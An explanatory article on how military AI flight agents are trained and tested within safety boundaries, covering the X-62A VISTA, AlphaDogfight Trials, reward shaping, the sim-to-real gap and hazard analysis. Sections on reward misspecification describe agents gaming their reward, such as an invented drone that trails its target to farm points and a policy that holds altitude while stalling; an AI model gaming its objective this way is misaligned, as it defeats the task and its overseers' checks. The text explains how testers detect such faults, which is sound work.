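# Sandboxed Learning and Testing of AI Agents in Military Aircraft Development

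## What a sandbox is when the software under test flies an aircraft

Sandboxed testing of AI agents in military aviation means letting trained software fly a simulated or real aircraft within limits that keep its mistakes from killing anyone or destroying the aircraft. An agent here is software that chooses an aircraft's actions from what it observes, and most agents in the field are neural networks. The best-documented work is American. In December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents from two research programmes flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The following year an agent flew the same jet in mock combat against a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first event of its kind. Much of the demand for this work comes from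 the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, through which the US Air Force intends to buy uncrewed jets that fly alongside its crewed fighters.

Automatic flight is far older than machine learning. The Sperry Corporation developed the first autopilot in 1912, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* by the test pilot Gregory Search (2025). The autopilot measured heading and attitude and moved the elevator and rudder in response. Because people wrote rules of this kind, they could read them and work out which cases looked dangerous. In *The AI Test Force*, Prince's article for the Air Force's own magazine, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School in 2024, compares such rules to a car's cruise control. It is much harder to write rules for driving through New York traffic than for holding a set speed, and Valpiani expects military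 aviation to be more like driving in that traffic.

Machine learning gets round this by fitting a large set of numbers to experience, but nobody can read the result as they would read a list of rules. Software testers usually judge thoroughness by which parts of a program their tests have run. This fails for a neural network because a single input exercises practically every neuron, so the first test gives full coverage and the measure means very little. Sheer repetition won't work either. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The Air Force's account of the 2023 flights, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), attributes a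 historical prohibition on machine learning in aircraft to high risk and the lack of independent control.

Developers have to fly an agent before they fully understand it, because flight tests are part of how they learn what it does. After the first X-62A flights, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's programme, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023). Developers therefore need a sandbox, a bounded setting in which an agent can fail without harm to people or assets beyond the test risk that the organisers have accepted.

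### An agent that learns to hold altitude

Take an invented case, in which an aircraft should stay at 20,000 feet. Ten times a second the agent receives an observation made up of two numbers: *e*, the height still to gain in feet, and *v*, the rate of climb in feet per second. It returns an action *a*, the fraction of full back-stick to apply. The mapping from observations to actions is the agent's policy. A very simple policy would be

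*a* = *w*₁*e* − *w*₂*v*

with *w*₁ = 0.0002 and *w*₂ = 0.004. An aircraft that is 300 feet low and sinking at 10 feet per second then gets 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, a tenth of full back-stick. Anyone can see what the two weights do: *w*₁ brings the aircraft towards its height, and *w*₂ damps the motion so that it does not overshoot. Put a modest neural network in place of the formula, with two inner layers of 64 units each, and the two weights become about 4,400, none of which means much by itself.

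In reinforcement learning, an algorithm sets those weights instead of a person. The developer writes a reward, which is a score for each moment of flight. It might be *r* = 1 − |*e*|/1,000, which gives 0.7 points at 300 feet off and 1 point at the right height. Training begins with random weights, so the simulated aircraft wanders and scores badly. The algorithm then changes the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the next run starts. Hobbs and colleagues say this takes thousands to millions of simulated interactions. Their analysis assumes an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which trains two networks: an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. If the critic predicts 60 points from some moment on and the run scores 66, the algorithm makes the actions in that run somewhat more likely.

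Training optimises only the reward, so a policy may neglect anything the developer left out of the reward. The formula above leaves out airspeed. An aircraft with too little thrust can hold its height for a while by raising its nose and slowing down, and if every training run stops after thirty seconds, the stall comes too late to lower the score. A policy trained this way could get an excellent score while flying dangerously, and inspecting its 4,400 weights would not make the problem obvious.

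Agents for real fighters have the same structure but use more numbers. In DARPA's programme, according to Search, the agent controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. The opponent's aircraft supplied its own position and motion, so the agent did not have to find it with radar or a camera. That description may take fewer than 100 numbers. The agent's commands still went through hand-written control software, because the F-16 is unstable without its flight computers, which work out how to move the control surfaces in response to the stick.

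### What "adjusting its own code" means

People use this phrase for three different arrangements, and the agent doesn't edit a program in any of them. Learning changes the weights but not the program that multiplies and adds them.

The first arrangement is training in simulation, as in the altitude example. The learning algorithm changes the weights repeatedly without a person approving each change, and no aircraft leaves the ground. The German company Helsing trained its Centaur agent this way before the agent flew on a Saab Gripen E fighter in May 2025. Helsing's Antoine Bordes spoke of roughly 50 years of pilot experience gathered in a few hours. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) explains that this refers to flying in the virtual world.

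The military programmes usually retrain and reload the agent between flights. Developers freeze the policy, loading it onto the aircraft with weights that no longer change. After the flight, engineers study the data, retrain or otherwise revise the agent on the ground, and load a new frozen policy. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team can fly an agent, update it from flight data and fly the new version within hours. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that DARPA's programme retrained its agents daily, with engineers working overnight to have the jet ready by morning. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed over 21 flights, but the team made those changes, so the figure does not measure how much any agent altered itself.

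The Air Force's public accounts rarely state outright that an agent's weights stay fixed in flight, but they consistently describe engineers updating the agents between flights, which is fairly strong indirect evidence. Some descriptions are less clear. Valpiani told Aerospace America that new software often went onto the X-62A while it was taxiing or already airborne, but loading a finished agent in the air does not mean that the agent learns there. Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, credit the jet with developing capabilities "in real-time using machine learning", which sounds like learning in flight. However, the flight they describe had agents responding in real time to a simulated threat, which a frozen policy can do.

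Each reload also produces a different agent, so flight evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a project that instead kept one policy unchanged through all its later flights so that the results would stay comparable. The team kept the policy even after finding that a bug in the training simulator had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy still intercepted its targets in real flight, with some loss of performance.

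A policy with frozen weights can still behave differently when the system around it changes. In *BVR Sim* (2026), a study of simulated air combat, a policy trained only on an F-16 flew four other aircraft types without retraining. With the same weights, it won an average of 45.5% of its fights when each type had its own low-level controller beneath the policy, and 13.2% when they all used the F-16's controller.

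In the remaining arrangement, the controller changes its own parameters in the air, for example to compensate for damage. This is rarer and harder to clear for flight, because the controller tested before take-off may change during the flight.

### Four kinds of boundary

Hobbs and colleagues analysed a flight test called Have Leash while it was still hypothetical. In their plan, a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft from a distant starting position into formation with a human-piloted leader. The plan contains all the main boundaries that developers put around an agent.

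The simulator is the only place where a complete failure wastes nothing but computing time. It protects aircraft, crew and bystanders, and part of that protection can continue after take-off. In Have Leash, the leader may be a real aircraft, a person in a ground simulator or a computed track, and a wingman can fly into a computed leader without hitting anything. The simulator's weakness is that its model of the aircraft and the air may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, as with the turning bug.

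Automatic monitors protect the aircraft and its crew from errors that develop too fast for a person to catch, but they enforce only the limits their designers thought to include. Have Leash has two. Run time assurance alters a command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft outside its permitted airspace, and safety trips disconnect the experimental controller when the aircraft reaches a preset limit. The limits are well within what the airframe can withstand, which leaves room for a recovery. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that alters commands, flown on the X-62A in September 2024.

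The safety pilot in the test aircraft guards against everything else, and can switch the agent off and take control. If a stray aircraft approaches during Have Leash, the safety pilot flies the wingman until the traffic has gone. A person needs time to notice trouble and act, so this protection works best when there is plenty of height and distance to spare. Shield AI is one of the companies whose agents flew the X-62A, and its *Autonomy for the World* lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the "knock-it-off" criteria, the conditions for breaking off a mock fight.

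The closed range protects people who have no part in the test. In Have Leash, a human flies the aircraft into and out of the range. The agent has control only inside it, by day, in clear weather, within a fixed altitude band and with no other traffic nearby except a camera aircraft. Saab, by contrast, advertises that the Gripen E can fly Centaur outside military test ranges, as TWZ reports, though a test pilot was aboard and remained in command. An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot, so safety depends more on the monitor and the range.

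### The X-62A and the "autonomy sandbox"

The X-62A was built as a Block 30 F-16D and first flew as VISTA in 1992, with a simulation system that lets it imitate the handling of other aircraft. Casem (2021), in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*, quotes the school's chief test pilot as saying that almost a thousand students and staff had used it to practise testing aircraft with dangerously poor handling. Such training requires a quick way to return to normal F-16 handling, so the aircraft already had much of the protection that AI agents would later need.

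The Air Force gave the jet its present name in June 2021, during an upgrade that added a Lockheed Martin computer system able to host agents from different developers. According to Breaking Defense, the pilot in the back seat brings the jet to the right height and speed, the person in front loads an agent from a tablet, and a button in the cockpit starts autonomous flight. The back-seat pilot can shut the agent off at any point, and the simulation system disengages automatically if the jet violates preset constraints. At the end of 2022, only three people were qualified for the back seat.

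Three organisations recur in this work. The Test Pilot School trains the Air Force's test pilots and engineers and operates the X-62A. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran the Air Combat Evolution programme, which used dogfighting to develop AI that pilots could trust. The Air Force Research Laboratory put about $15 million into the upgrade and ran a parallel programme on navigation and combat beyond visual range.

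The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development*, written before the first AI flights, uses "safety sandbox" to mean the preset limits at which the system disconnects. The laboratory's programme lead, Matthew Niemiec, expected a tenfold gain in testing throughput from a pilot aboard who could always turn the software off. In Prince's article, Valpiani uses "autonomy sandbox" for the whole facility, an aircraft on which developers can try immature software that may perform badly. He wants one because learned algorithms are hard to scrutinise and, he says, may respond differently to the same request made twice. They therefore need a more robust safety environment before anyone can trust them in less controlled places.

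These boundaries reduce the risk to a level that the testers accept, but don't eliminate it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend starting with a simulated leader because two live aircraft might collide, and they call the safety pilot the last line of safety. Valpiani's statement that aircraft and crew are "never really at risk" inside the boundaries is therefore stronger than the engineering analysis supports.

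### From simulator to operating unit

Testers remove the boundaries gradually. Search describes a build-up from software simulation through tests on the aircraft's hardware to live flight. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, that the X-62A agents moved to live engagements only once they were routinely safe in simulation. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy* distinguishes the X-62A's "developmental testing sandbox" from the operational environments of VENOM, an Air Force project that fits ordinary F-16s for autonomous flight. The division is not strict, since the X-62A flew with live infrared sensor data in April 2026, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

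| Stage | What is real | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training in simulation | Nothing but the agent | Can the agent learn the task at all? |
| Software test in simulation | The frozen policy | Does it keep to the safety rules in simulated flights outside its training? |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The aircraft's computers, fed with simulated flight data | Does the policy behave the same way, and fast enough, on the computers that will fly? |
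| X-62A flight, simulated opponent | The aircraft and the air | How large is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real behaviour? |
| X-62A flight, live opponent | A second crewed aircraft | Is the agent safe close to other people? |
| VENOM F-16 flight | Operational aircraft and sensors | Can the agent cope with imperfect information? |
| Uncrewed aircraft and operating units | Flight with nobody aboard, and ordinary users | Does the system stay safe and useful without a safety pilot? |

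## Training and testing in simulation

Much of the public information about training air-combat agents comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament that DARPA held in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for its Air Combat Evolution programme. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the tournament from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from a university research institute to Lockheed Martin. Each team had to produce an agent that could fly a simulated F-16 and win a dogfight, a close-range fight between two aircraft.

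The teams' agents fought APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and one another in May. The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day the agents fought APL's again, and on the second they played a round robin. The top four competed in a knockout round on the third day, and the winner then fought a human F-16 pilot.

### What the agent observes and controls

The simulator relies on a flight-dynamics model, a program that calculates how the aircraft moves. APL used JSBSim, an open-source model that several later projects also use. At each small time step, the model uses the aircraft's speed, its angle to the airflow and the positions of its controls to calculate the forces and turning moments on the aircraft. It then uses these to calculate the aircraft's movement over that step. The simulation can run faster than real time, so an agent can complete many fights in the time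 that one real fight would take.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. The simulator gave the agent its own position, velocity, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, all without sensor noise. The agent issued aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands 50 times per simulated second, and the F-16's simulated flight control system acted on them.

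The simulated aircraft fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose. At 2,000 feet that cone is about 70 feet across. The damage per second at a distance of *d* feet was

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

which comes to 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, either through damage or because it dropped below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

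### Building the reward

That score alone gives a new agent almost nothing to learn from. An agent that moves the stick at random will rarely point within a degree of an aircraft 2,000 feet away, so nearly every run earns zero and the scores don't show which actions were better. Developers usually add smaller rewards for progress towards the goal, a technique called reward shaping.

Lockheed's main shaping term for shooting was based on the angle *θ* between the agent's nose and the opponent, from 0 to 180 degrees:

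*r* = −(*θ*/180)^(4/9)

Turning from 90 degrees off target to 81 increases this reward by about 0.03, while turning from 10 degrees to 1 increases it by about 0.18. The last nine degrees of aim therefore earn the agent roughly five times as much reward as nine degrees of rough turning. A second term rewarded the agent while the opponent was in front of its gun, and a third penalized it when the positions were reversed. A penalty for flying low reached 2 points per step at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at the 1,000-foot floor, so the agent began losing points before it was low enough to lose the fight.

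The team trained three policies with different rewards. One learned to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent can do little in response. Another went for close shots that did the most damage. The third, more cautious policy was rewarded equally for shots at all ranges. The team then froze all three and trained a fourth network to choose, ten times a second, which of them should fly. Each of the three policies took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week.

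DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages behaviour nobody intended and keeps an agent close to solutions the developer already had in mind. For APL's agents they relied more on curriculum learning, in which the agent starts on an easy version of the task and moves to a harder one each time it wins often enough. This keeps the final reward simple, but someone still has to design the sequence of tasks.

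### Self-play and leagues

An agent trained against only one opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. APL therefore supplied opponents of increasing difficulty. The easiest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. "Bud" recognised a few situations and had a scripted response to each, such as braking hard when an enemy closed in from behind so that the enemy would overshoot. The hardest was an agent that had learned by self-play, which means fighting copies of itself.

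In APL's system, the newest agent trained through self-play, fighting opponents drawn from a store of its own earlier, frozen versions. The stronger versions were drawn more often. Once the agent won a large enough share of these fights, the system added a frozen copy of it to the store and training continued. APL compared the versions using Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four.

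Agents train against old versions of themselves because tactics can't always be ranked from best to worst. Tactic A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. An agent that practises only against its latest self can cycle through these tactics indefinitely, forgetting how to beat C while it learns to beat B. A league, which is a varied pool of past versions and other opponents, penalises this forgetting. Lockheed's league had thirty opponents besides the current agent, including some imitations of rival teams' agents. Harder opponents came up more often, but each opponent's chance of selection stayed between 0.2% and 11.7%, so none disappeared from training.

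*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to team fights. The agents start against stationary targets, then face opponents that move at random and opponents that follow written rules, and at the last two levels fight their own earlier policies. The simulation is much simpler than APL's because all the aircraft stay at one altitude and the agents have perfect information. An agent trained there cannot learn to trade height for speed, which is basic to real air combat. A league is also limited, even in a better simulator, because it covers only the tactics its members use and they all fly on the same simulated physics.

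### The 5–0 result

Heron Systems, a small defence contractor from Maryland, won the tournament. On 20 August 2020, its agent beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" by five fights to none. Johns Hopkins APL's press release and Pat Host's Janes article, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*, both give this score. Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 in a separate match against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course.

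If the agent and the pilot were equally good, the agent would win 5–0 about 3% of the time, so the agent was very probably better than this pilot at this game. But the game favoured the agent by giving it the opponent's exact position and motion. A real fighter has to find its opponent with radar, infrared or the pilot's eyes, all of which can be wrong or lose track. The simulator also counted damage when the agent held its aircraft's nose on the target, so the agent didn't have to fire a gun or aim ahead of a moving aircraft.

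APL tried to give the pilot the same information as the agent by displaying the opponent's range, closing speed and relative height in his virtual-reality headset. But he had to read gauges while flying, in equipment that fighter pilots don't normally train with, whereas the agent received every number fifty times a second.

The rules also favoured some tactics that would be reckless in a real aircraft. Heron's agent won largely by flying at its opponent nose to nose and shooting, a difficult attack that pilots seldom attempt. Under the rules Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft lost health only through gun damage or by dropping below the 1,000-foot floor, so a near-collision carried no penalty. Two of Lockheed's three policies also learned to attack head-on, because their aiming reward did not depend on which way the opponent was facing.

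DeMay and colleagues conclude that agents could surpass human experts. That holds for aiming and manoeuvring under these rules, but the trials did not test whether an agent could find an enemy, fight with uncertain information or fly safely near other people. DARPA (2020) described the trials as a foundation for testing algorithms and measuring pilots' trust on actual aircraft in the programme's next stage.

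### A reward that pays for the wrong behaviour

Head-on attacks could still win, but a badly chosen reward can also lead an agent away from its task altogether. Researchers call this reward misspecification. In an invented example, a developer trains a small drone to ram an intruding drone. The developer gives it 0.5 points for each second it keeps the target in the middle of its camera image, because it has to see the target to hit it. A hit earns 100 points and ends the run, which otherwise stops after 300 seconds.

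If the drone hits after *t* seconds, its total is 0.5*t* + 100. A hit after 10 seconds earns 105 points, while a hit after 299 seconds of trailing the target earns almost 250. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to follow the intruder for almost five minutes before hitting it. Most algorithms count later rewards for somewhat less, which reduces this effect but does not necessarily remove it. The developer can fix the reward by making the bonus for a hit equal to the seconds remaining. The total becomes 0.5*t* + (300 − *t*), or 300 − 0.5*t*, so every second of delay lowers the total by half a point. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* uses a bonus of this form on a real interceptor drone, specifically to stop it loitering.

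A tester who watched only the training score would miss the fault, because the score would climb as the drone got better at trailing. Testers therefore need to measure success at the task separately from the reward. The interception team classified each simulated run as a hit, a lost target, a near miss, a loss of control or a time-out. In the invented case, a rising score together with many time-outs or very late hits would reveal the fault. *BVR Sim*, a simulator for long-range air combat, records each part of the reward separately, so a developer could see that most of the points came from the camera term.

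Lockheed also had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recordings of its agents' fights, and the team kept revising the rewards until the behaviour looked right. The team also tracked results against each opponent separately. If one opponent caused an unusual number of crashes into the floor, the agent needed better low-altitude tactics, even if its overall record was good.

Some faults in a reward scheme can be found by arithmetic before any training. Selmonaj and colleagues give 1 to 2 points for a kill, and take away 2 for being shot down and 5 for leaving the permitted area. They chose the numbers so that an agent that destroys two opponents and then flies out of bounds still ends with a negative score, at best 4 − 5 = −1. With three kills it could finish at 6 − 5 = +1, so the penalty is only certain to outweigh the kills when there are no more than two opponents. The kill reward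 also includes a term meant to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but as printed, the term grows with the share of ammunition already spent and so gives a larger reward for a wasteful kill. The error may be in the paper rather than the code, which a tester could check by counting the rounds the trained agents fire.

### Two open environments

The AlphaDogfight agents had a single fixed task. Recent open-source environments make it easier to change the task. Search wrote one of them, Tunnel, because he thought the Air Force depended too heavily on the X-62A. He argues that one hand-crafted F-16 is too expensive and time-consuming to support a plan for more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Teams in DARPA's programme often needed months to learn its software. They had to accept a fixed set of observations, actions and training methods, and sometimes gave up trying other algorithms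 in order to meet the schedule. He says the jet was also limited to air-to-air fights against cooperative opponents, with no real sensors. The X-62A flew with live infrared data in April 2026, so his point about sensors is partly out of date, but his argument about cost and access to a single aircraft still stands.

Tunnel has three files and fewer than 300 lines of code. The agent flies a simulated F-16 down a corridor about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide and high. Simulated range-finders give it the distance to the walls. Search first penalised the agent for straying from the centre line. He later rewarded it instead for passing a series of markers, each worth more than the last.

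Agents trained by reinforcement learning reached the end in some runs but not reliably, and did worse when they also received the aircraft's own speed and attitude. A simple hand-written controller reached the end reliably, as did an agent trained to copy an existing autopilot (behavioural cloning). Search spent only about a week on this work, so the results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do with more effort. They do support his advice to choose the simplest method that does the job reliably.

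*BVR Sim* covers air combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other by radar and fire missiles. Every 0.4 seconds, the policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire. A conventional controller, written separately for each aircraft type, turns these choices into stick and throttle movements. The policy does not have to learn to keep the aircraft stable, so in principle it can be transferred from one aircraft type to another.

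The policy trained only on the F-16 depended on this controller far more when flying some aircraft types than others. The table gives its win rates against a fixed rule-based opponent, with 960 fights for each combination.

| Simulated aircraft | With its own controller | With the F-16's controller |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.81% | 53.13% |
| F-15 | 47.40% | 24.90% |
| F/A-18 | 22.00% | 1.88% |
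| F-22 | 80.11% | 0.00% |
| F-4N | 32.47% | 26.04% |
| Mean of the four unseen types | 45.50% | 13.21% |

Both F-16 entries come from the same set-up, so the small difference between them gives a rough measure of the random variation. The differences for the F/A-18 and F-22 are too large to come from chance in the fights. On the F-22, the same policy went from winning four fights in five to winning none, purely because the controller beneath it did not suit the aircraft. A tester's approval of a policy therefore applies only to its use with a particular controller. Training on all five types raised the average across them from 46.96% to 55.29%.

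The developers report that they could recover only the overall percentages from an older experiment, not the records of individual fights. They did not repeat the training from different random starting points, so another run might have given a policy that transfers better or worse. They also note that the radar and missile models are simplified and that the simulation of electronic warfare, weather and terrain is incomplete. They claim only that a policy can keep useful tactics across several simulated aircraft when each has a suitable controller. All five aircraft exist in the same simulator, so the experiment does not show how the policy would perform on a real F-15.

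### The sim-to-real gap

The X-62A flights revealed differences between simulated and real behaviour on a full-size aircraft. The causes of this sim-to-real gap are easier to follow on a small aircraft whose developers published their mistakes. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes a propeller-driven drone that weighs about 2.9 kilograms and has a 1.7-metre wingspan. A neural network receives estimates of the target's position from a camera and directly sets the throttle and control surfaces.

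Aerodynamics is one source of the gap. The team flew the drone three times to estimate the numbers that the simulator needs, such as how quickly lift grows as the nose comes up. No single simulator can match both the second and third flights, although the team thought they agreed well. At 15 metres per second, with the wing at 3 degrees to the airflow and the elevator neutral, the second flight's numbers give about 34 newtons of lift, enough to make the drone climb, while the third flight's give about 28 newtons, which just supports it.

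The team responded with domain randomisation, varying the simulated aircraft from one training run to the next. By the later stages of training, the aircraft's properties varied by up to 30% either way, more than enough to cover a disagreement of this size. A policy that can fly all these aircraft is more likely to be able to fly the real one. It also tends to fly cautiously, because it isn't tuned to the exact behaviour of any one aircraft, and the team accepts that this reduced performance to some extent.

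Sensors are another source of error. In training, the simulated camera became less accurate with distance and sometimes lost the target. Its chance of detecting the target at a given moment was about 73% at 50 metres and about 40% at 150 metres. The team grouped the missed detections into longer gaps, since a filter easily smooths over single missing frames. They also delayed the detections, but did not simulate false ones. In the first flight against a real target, the camera locked onto something else, perhaps a bird or another aircraft. The operators mistook it for the target drone and switched on the policy, and the interceptor chased it.

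Delay also caused problems. The policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second, but in early flights the drone's telemetry, the measurements of its own motion, arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. A hit means coming within 3 metres, and at 25 metres per second the drone travels half a metre between updates at 50 a second but 2.5 metres at 10 a second. If it is rolling at 115 degrees per second, its bank angle changes by about 2 degrees between updates at the faster rate and more than 11 at the slower one. The policy had learned how the aircraft responds over a much shorter interval, so it was correcting for a situation that had already passed. The team names matching the two rates as one of its key insights, but it made other changes during the same period, so it is not known how much of the later success came from the faster updates.

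Two other differences between simulation and real flight were unrelated to physics. An early version of the policy received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In real flight, the software ran continuously while a person switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this number grew far beyond anything in training and the policy behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input. Simulated runs also stopped at the moment of a hit, so the policy had no training for what to do next. In real flight, the drone flew past the target, which existed only in software, and then turned sharply to find it again.

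Even a change of computer can alter an agent's behavior. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on different types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At fifty outputs a second, these differences were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. Lockheed fixed this by cutting the observations to six decimal places and the actions to two during training. This is one reason to repeat tests on the computers the aircraft will carry.

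After the interception team dealt with its main problems, the policy worked in some flight tests but not all. The drone flew through the position of a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts, and came within 3 metres of a moving one in four of eight. In two of those eight, it veered away, probably because the estimate of the target's position was outside the range seen in training. Against a real drone, the team counts three successes in six engagements. In those three, the pilots took over to avoid a collision. The closest distances, estimated from video, were roughly 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, which the team regards as upper limits. The drone can clearly chase and close on a real aircraft, but only one of the three estimates is close to the 3-metre standard used in simulation.

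### Many trials on possibly wrong physics

Simulation is the only practical way to run a policy through thousands of varied encounters. The interception team ran 48,384 simulated engagements to compare its policy with two classical guidance methods, then changed one condition at a time. The policy hit 83.3% of targets when it approached from behind and 47.2% when it came in at 45 degrees. Against a target flying steadily at 20 metres per second, faster than most targets in training, it hit 70.2%, while a simple rule of always pointing at the target hit 91.8%. Learning this from flight tests would have required hundreds of near-collisions.

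Simulation can also produce events too rare to study in flight testing. Search cites Air Force guidance that counts a risk of one in 10 million as negligible. On a desktop processor, *BVR Sim* runs a one-against-one fight about 104 times faster than real time, so a five-minute fight takes about three seconds. Ten million fights would take eleven months on a single process, or about eight hours split across a thousand processes. Flying them in real aircraft would take more than 800,000 hours. Developers can also start a run from a stall, a dive towards the ground or a head-on pass, without waiting for one to occur.

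None of these runs can reveal an error in the simulator they all share. The turning bug in the interception study arose because the program mixed up acceleration relative to the ground with acceleration relative to the aircraft. This added a false force that pushed against every turn. For a drone flying at 25 metres per second and turning at half a radian per second, the false acceleration is 12.5 metres per second squared, more than the acceleration due to gravity. The policy passed through its training stages with the bug in place, and more runs would only have measured its performance under the wrong physics more precisely.

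Developers can look for errors in a simulator by comparing it with recorded flights, or by moving an agent to a second simulator written by other people. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) train agents in JSBSim and then run them in VR-Forces, a commercial military simulator that can calculate the aircraft's motion itself. The connection they built between the two programs could be used for this kind of check. A policy that depends on a flaw in one program may well fail in the other, unless both share the same mistaken assumption about the real aircraft.

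The interception team found its bug only after the flights had succeeded. Luckily, the bug made turning harder in training than in reality, so the real drone could do everything the policy required. If the bug had made turning easier, the policy would have learned to rely on turns that the real drone could not make, and its simulated results would have looked better.

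## From simulator to aircraft: hazard analysis, bench tests and clearance to fly

A newly trained version of a dogfighting agent may win most of its simulated fights, but all of those fights used the same simulated physics. Before flying it, the team still has to find out whether it works on the aircraft's own computers and make sure that nobody gets hurt if it flies badly. Protecting people mostly means preparing the aircraft and its safety limits, which can take years. The team doesn't have to repeat that work for each version, so engineers can change an agent overnight.

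### Repeat runs and entry criteria

Engineers begin with regression tests, in which the new version of an agent flies the same scenarios as earlier versions, to check whether a change that fixed one fault has caused another. The VENOM project for autonomous F-16s has simulated its agents since 2024. Its test engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions vary, according to Major Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron in King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. The engineers then send recommendations to the developers, who change the agent.

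The engineers need this many runs because a good average can hide rare failures. For example, the previous version might win 900 of 1,000 fights and go below the minimum altitude once, while the new one wins 930 and goes below it twelve times. The new version fights better, but it should go back for more training.

Shield AI describes three phases for its X-62A agents: validation in simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and supervised flights. The company expected an agent to destroy its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began with the advantage, and to be destroyed in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. It also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls, how efficiently it used g-forces and how accurately it aimed the gun. In flight, the company wanted almost no violations of rules such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000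 feet.

These figures come from the company's promotional case study, which does not name the opponents or give the number of fights or the agents' scores. A 90% kill rate means little unless we know how good the opponent was. The company's phrase "near-zero" violations also allows for a few. Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 700 feet per second, close a 1,000-foot gap in about 0.7 seconds, so even a rare violation could kill someone if the agent's training were the only protection.

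### On the bench

VENOM's engineers use software-in-the-loop tests to check that the agent can exchange data with the aircraft's systems. A version that sends commands in the wrong format can go back to its developers before it takes up time on scarce hardware.

A hardware-in-the-loop test then runs the agent on real aircraft computers fed with simulated flight data. It can reveal slow responses and the tiny numerical differences between processors that changed the results of some of Lockheed Martin's simulated fights. McMullen says the main purpose for VENOM is safety. Engineers use an F-16 flight simulator to confirm that no command from the agent can damage the aircraft or injure the pilot.

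The limits have to hold whatever the agent commands, so engineers can learn more by testing them with commands that a well-behaved agent would never give. The limits also have to account for the person on board, since an F-16 can survive turns that would make its pilot lose consciousness. According to King, the VENOM tests examine how to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what the pilot can physically tolerate. If a harmful command gets past the limits, the engineers have to fix them as well as the agent.

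### Working back from the accident

Bench tests find only the faults that engineers think to test for, so engineers need a systematic way to decide what to look for. One such method is Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Many older methods concentrate on parts that break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, or in which a person acts on wrong information.

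Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to Have Leash, their hypothetical formation-flying test, before anyone had built the system, so the results could shape its design. In 2015, an analyst used the same method for a real test called Have Raider, in which a conventional controller flew the aircraft now known as the X-62A into formation. The aircraft's automatic collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection. The Have Leash plan replaces the conventional controller with a neural network and lets the automatic monitor change the network's commands.

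An STPA begins with accidents, meaning losses that the people responsible will not accept. Have Leash lists five: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to or loss of the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the test's goals. A failed test counts as an accident partly because the crew would have to repeat the flight and its risks.

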